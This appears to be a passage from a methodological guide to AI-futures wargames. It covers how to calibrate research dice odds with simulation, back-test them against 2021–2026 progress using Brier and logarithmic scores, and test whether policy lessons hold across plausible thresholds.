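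An exploratory game benefits from a wide range of paces because it is meant to show what players would do in different futures. With only a few sessions, assigning the paces is safer than drawing them at random. If a designer runs three sessions and flips a coin before each to choose a slow or fast pace, all three will have the same pace a quarter of the time. Assigning one slow, one medium and one fast session covers the range, but the designer then can't treat the share of good endings as a probability.

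A game that compares policies should have as little luck as players will tolerate, and it should test each policy at the same set of research speeds. The designer can use a deck of cards or partial success for ordinary research, record the odds of any decisive roll, and report slow and fast games separately. If a treaty works only in slow games, an average over all the games would hide the most useful result.

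## Testing the odds against past progress and in simulated play

A designer can simulate thousands of games on a computer to find many mistakes in the research odds before anyone plays. *Models of Models* recommends this kind of simulation for evaluating a wargame's rules and choosing its starting conditions. For research odds, the main result to check is the date advanced AI arrives, which the designer can compare with a forecast.

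### Simulating the rules

Suppose a game starts in January 2027 with six-month turns and three labs, each with three research dice. The first capability level is an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, and the second is one that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. A 5 or 6 on any die raises a lab by one level. The designer wants the odds of reaching the second level by the end of the second turn to match the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which is a 35 to 65% chance before 2028.

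A quick check on one lab looks reassuring. It gains a level in 70% of turns, so it gains two levels in two turns about 50% of the time, right in the middle of the range. A short program plays the whole game instead:

```
repeat 10,000 times
    set every lab's level to 0
    for turn = 1 to 8
        for each lab
            dice = number its strategy assigns to research
            roll the dice
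            if any die shows 5 or 6, raise the lab's level by 1
        if any lab has reached level 2
            record the turn and start the next game
    if no lab reached level 2, record "later"
report the share of games that ended by each turn
```

This game is simple enough to work out exactly, and a simulation of 10,000 games will usually come within one percentage point of the exact answer. The second level arrives before 2028 in 87% of games, because three labs are rolling and only one has to succeed. If a lab succeeds only on a 6, the figure falls to 44%, which is within the forecast's range.

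The designer should also check later dates. Suppose they think there is a one-in-three chance that the second level won't have arrived by the end of 2030. If only a 6 succeeds, it arrives by then in more than 99% of games. No single threshold can solve this, because a roll hard enough to allow for late arrivals would make early ones too rare. To fix it, the facilitator flips a coin before play to set a hidden pace. In fast games a 5 or 6 succeeds, as before, and in slow games a lab needs two 6s in the same turn.

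| Rule | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's target | 35–65% | – | 67% |
| A 5 or 6 succeeds | 87% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| Only a 6 succeeds | 44% | 92% | over 99% |
| Coin flip for a fast or slow game | 44% | 54% | 65% |

If every date is too early or too late, the designer needs to change the threshold. If the middle date is right but the dates are too close together, the designer needs to add a hidden pace. The game's structure can also be at fault. With four levels instead of two, for example, no lab could finish before the end of 2028, however many dice it rolled. The designer would need shorter turns, fewer levels or a rule that lets a lab gain two levels at once.

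The program also needs some simple strategies for the labs. The 44% figure, for games where only a 6 counts, is based on every lab putting all three dice into research. If each lab moves one die to safety work, it drops to 25%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in their games. If theft brings every lab up to the leader's level between turns, the 44% rises to 65%. Since the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, the designer should compare it with games in which labs race, including theft if the rules allow it.

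### Going back and forth between simulation and play

Simulated labs only do what their designer thought of. Few designers, for example, would have programmed China's attack on Alphabet in the online game of Intelligence Rising. Games with human players can reveal what the designer missed. *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis* (Davis, 2017) describes a study of crisis planning on the Korean peninsula that started with a model based on theory. A wargame in Seoul confirmed much of the model but exposed gaps, and the team then added options and considerations.

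In *Adding Shots on Target*, Bartels (2017) gives an example from a RAND project on conflict in space. The team had a model of how a crisis might escalate, but before paying for a program to examine thousands of cases, it ran a short manual game with experts. The players escalated as the model predicted, because they wanted to appear strong. They also took some actions only to signal their intentions. The model didn't include such actions, so the team decided to add them.

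The designer of an AI game can do the same after each playtest. If players keep bombing data centres, the designer needs to add that strategy to the program and recheck the arrival dates. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* calls for at least one complete playtest and ideally two, with the second testing the changes made after the first. It adds that games with more rigid rules need more playtesting. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, advise using playtests to break the design at its weak points and then fixing them. To test research odds, a designer could ask one team to put everything into research from the first turn and another to do nothing but steal.

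### Starting the rule in the past

A simulation can match a wrong forecast, and more play won't reveal the error. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* warns that wargames used without other analysis don't validate anything. A back-test provides some outside evidence by running the game's research rule from a past date and comparing the results with what happened.

The designer might start in January 2021 and cover twelve six-month turns, to the end of 2026. Before looking at the results, they write down each capability level, the test that measures it and the score needed to reach it. They also decide how many dice the real labs would have had, since the rule can't give odds without an investment. Then, for each turn, they record the odds the rule gives for the next level and whether the labs reached that level during the turn.

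The Brier score and the logarithmic score both turn such a list into one number, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

As a small example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people answered questions about the coming year, including whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three ratings.

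| Forecast | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 | −ln 0.60 = 0.51 |
| 30% | (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 | −ln 0.30 = 1.20 |
| 65% | (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12 | −ln 0.65 = 0.43 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 50% for everything | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The forecasters put more than 50% on the correct answer for two of the three questions, but still scored slightly worse than someone who answered 50% every time would have. Three questions are far too few to judge them by, but the comparison with a simple alternative is worth copying, because a research rule that can't beat 50%, or the average rate of advance from an earlier period, adds nothing.

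Exaggerating the odds doesn't improve either score on average. If an event's true probability is q and the rule gives it p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q, as is the expected logarithmic score. The two scores differ most when an event happens that the rule treated as nearly impossible. If the 30% forecast had been 1%, its Brier score would have doubled to 0.98, while its logarithmic score would have almost quadrupled to 4.6. At 0% the logarithmic score is infinite. A rule that allows only one level per turn would get that score if two levels ever arrived in the same six months. This heavy penalty is useful for a game, because players can't prepare for something that the rules exclude.

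### Choosing the levels and the measurements

The spacing of the levels can determine the result. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 162.5 in early August 2026, about seven six-month turns later. With a level every 12 points, AI advanced three times in those seven turns, which suggests odds of 43% per turn. With a level every 7 points, it advanced five times, which suggests 71%. If a designer tries both spacings and keeps the one that fits their dice, the comparison no longer tests the odds.

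This can happen without any intention to cheat. Downes-Martin and colleagues say wargaming has three risk factors present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: researchers think they already know the answer, are under career pressure, and work in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment precisely. A designer who tests a rule on the past knows the answer better than most because they lived through it.

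The best protection is to use levels that someone else published before the period began, such as those in the AI Digest survey or the 2022 forecasting tournament. The designers of Intelligence Rising judged that the deliberately fast pace of their 2020 technology tree proved more accurate than their estimates, and they could use the tree's levels to test that judgement with a score. A designer without such a list can ask a colleague to write the levels without seeing the odds.

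Measurements also change while the odds are being tested. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, so the survey's fourth question about the ratings had no answer. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the final score covered only five of the seven tasks, and the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had no score. For OSWorld, a test of computer use, Epoch AI first gave a final score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. If a game had set the threshold for success at 70%, that correction would have changed the result from failure to success.

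The designer has to write down the version of each test, the date they will read the score, and what they will do if the test disappears. Dropping the question is usually fairest, because replacing the test with a similar one gives the designer another chance to choose the answer.

### What twelve turns can settle

Suppose the back-test finds five advances in twelve turns. The obvious estimate is 5/12, or 42% per turn, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 72%. If the true chance were 15%, five or more advances would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 72%, five or fewer would be just as rare. Any chance between those limits is reasonably compatible with the record.

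| One die per turn succeeds on | Chance per turn | Brier | Logarithmic | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 0.306 | 0.853 | Yes |
| 5 or 6 | 33% | 0.250 | 0.694 | Yes |
| 4 to 6 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | Yes |
| 3 to 6 | 67% | 0.306 | 0.810 | Yes |
| 2 to 6 | 83% | 0.417 | 1.121 | No |

The record rules out only one of the five thresholds. It can't distinguish a threshold of 5 (a 33% chance) from a threshold of 4 (50%), because the observed rate of 42% is exactly halfway between them and gives both the same Brier score. By the usual statistical standards, a designer would need about 65 turns, or more than 32 years of history, to tell these two chances apart.

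Splitting the same six years into shorter turns barely narrows the interval, because there are still only five advances. Five advances in 24 three-month turns give an interval of 7 to 42% per turn, or 14 to 67% over six months. A designer could define more levels to get more advances, but several of those advances would probably share a cause. The interval also assumes that the chance stayed the same for all six years. If progress sped up, even a perfect estimate of the average would be too low for a game that starts in 2027.

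A back-test can still catch a rule that is badly wrong. If a game's odds imply ten advances in the twelve turns and only five occurred, the designer has to change something. To choose between neighbouring faces of a die, the designer needs the forecast, the trend or their own judgement, and can't cite the back-test as support for the exact number.

### Lessons that depend on one face of the die

Since several thresholds remain plausible, the designer should run the game with each of them and check whether players would draw the same lessons. Davis (2022) describes a similar approach, "multiscenario analysis", in *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* and applies it to assumptions about an opponent's thinking and to the many uncertainties of military operations.

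One example is the choice between an export ban and an inspection treaty that needs three turns of negotiation. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the whole field rolls one die per turn for AGI and that the ban leads to a safe ending in 40% of games, however fast research moves. The treaty leads to a safe ending in 90% of games if governments sign it before AGI arrives, and in none if they don't.

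| The field's die succeeds on | Safe endings with the ban | Treaty after three turns | Treaty after one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 52% | 75% |
| 5 or 6 | 40% | 27% | 60% |
| 4 to 6 | 40% | 11% | 45% |
| 3 to 6 | 40% | 3% | 30% |

The three-turn treaty does better than the ban only if AGI requires a roll of 6. If a 5 also counts, the ban does much better, and twelve turns of history are too few to distinguish the two rules. A report on this game would therefore be misleading if it recommended either policy. It could accurately say that the treaty is better if the chance of AGI is below about 24% per turn, and that the record is consistent with anything from 15 to 72%. Readers could then apply their own estimate of the chance.

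The game supports negotiating faster much better than it supports choosing the treaty. A treaty that takes one turn beats one that takes three at every threshold, and it beats the ban until the chance of AGI reaches about 56% per turn. The finding about speed still depends on the invented 40% and 90%, which need the same testing.

Designers should change several numbers together, because a lesson may hold with either a faster pace or a weaker effect of spending, but not with both. Four thresholds, three values of λ and games with or without theft make 24 versions. A computer can play each version 10,000 times in a few minutes, but running even 24 sessions with people takes a large budget. Designers can use the simulation results to choose which versions people should play. In the treaty example, they should choose versions on either side of 24%, to test whether real negotiators behave differently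 when AGI seems close.

Bartels advises changing as little as possible between such games apart from the factor under study. She says a designer who has to change something else, such as the players or a faulty rule, should document it so that others can judge whether the comparison is fair. She also distinguishes exploring how far a result extends from confirming that it represents the real world. Running the treaty game at four speeds is exploration. To confirm the result, the designer would need other evidence, such as how long governments have taken to negotiate past inspection agreements.

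### Records and revisions

Facilitators should log every research roll with the turn, the lab, the number of dice, the stated odds, the result and any decision to overrule it. If a series of games includes 900 rolls at odds of one in three, about 300 should succeed, and 95% of the time the total will be between 272 and 328. A total of 350 would suggest that someone was miscounting dice or being generous. This comparison tests whether the results match the stated odds, but not whether one in three was a realistic choice. The NATO handbook also calls for recording the reasoning behind each result, which matters most when a facilitator has overruled the roll.

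The odds themselves belong in a public table. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend stating all expert advice, citations and assumptions at each milestone and in the final product, and having an independent board review the data and the adjudication. For the example game, part of the table might look like this:

| Number | Value in the rules | Source | Date | Range to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
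| Research threshold | 5 or 6 in fast games, two 6s in slow ones | Fitted to the forecast by Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | One face either way |
| Chance of a slow game | 50% | Designer's judgement | December 2026 | 25–75% |
| Effect of spending (λ) | 1, an ordinary dice pool | Chosen for simplicity | December 2026 | 0.3–1 |
| Chance that a finished system is safe | 70% | Designer's guess | December 2026 | 30–90% |

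A reader of such a table can see at once that three of the four numbers have no evidence behind them. The table would also let another group rerun the simulation or replace a number it disagrees with. *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames* notes that wargaming has no universal method of benchmarking, which makes results hard to reproduce and the value of the games hard to judge.

The designer should set a date for the table's next revision. The AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts quarterly, a sensible interval for a game about AI in 2027. The designer can also name events that would force an earlier revision, such as an advance that the rules gave less than a 5% chance. Each version should have a number, and games meant for comparison should all use the same version.

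When new evidence arrives, the designer can reuse the simulation by keeping only the runs that match it. Suppose that by July 2027 no lab has an AI that can replace the best human researchers. Among the simulated games with a coin flip, 97% of those where nobody gained the first level in the first turn are slow games. The next version should therefore make a slow game much more likely than 50%.

Lifland and colleagues did this with their own model in November. They kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up they had derived from METR's estimates. In those histories, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. When they also required the histories to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

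The method works best when many runs match the evidence. In the example game, 41% do, compared with under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model. When so few runs match, the rule itself may be wrong, and the runs that do match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues then looked for faults in their model's structure as well as its settings, but reached no strong conclusions. A game designer who gets so few matches should report how few runs matched along with the new odds, and test a wider range of settings.
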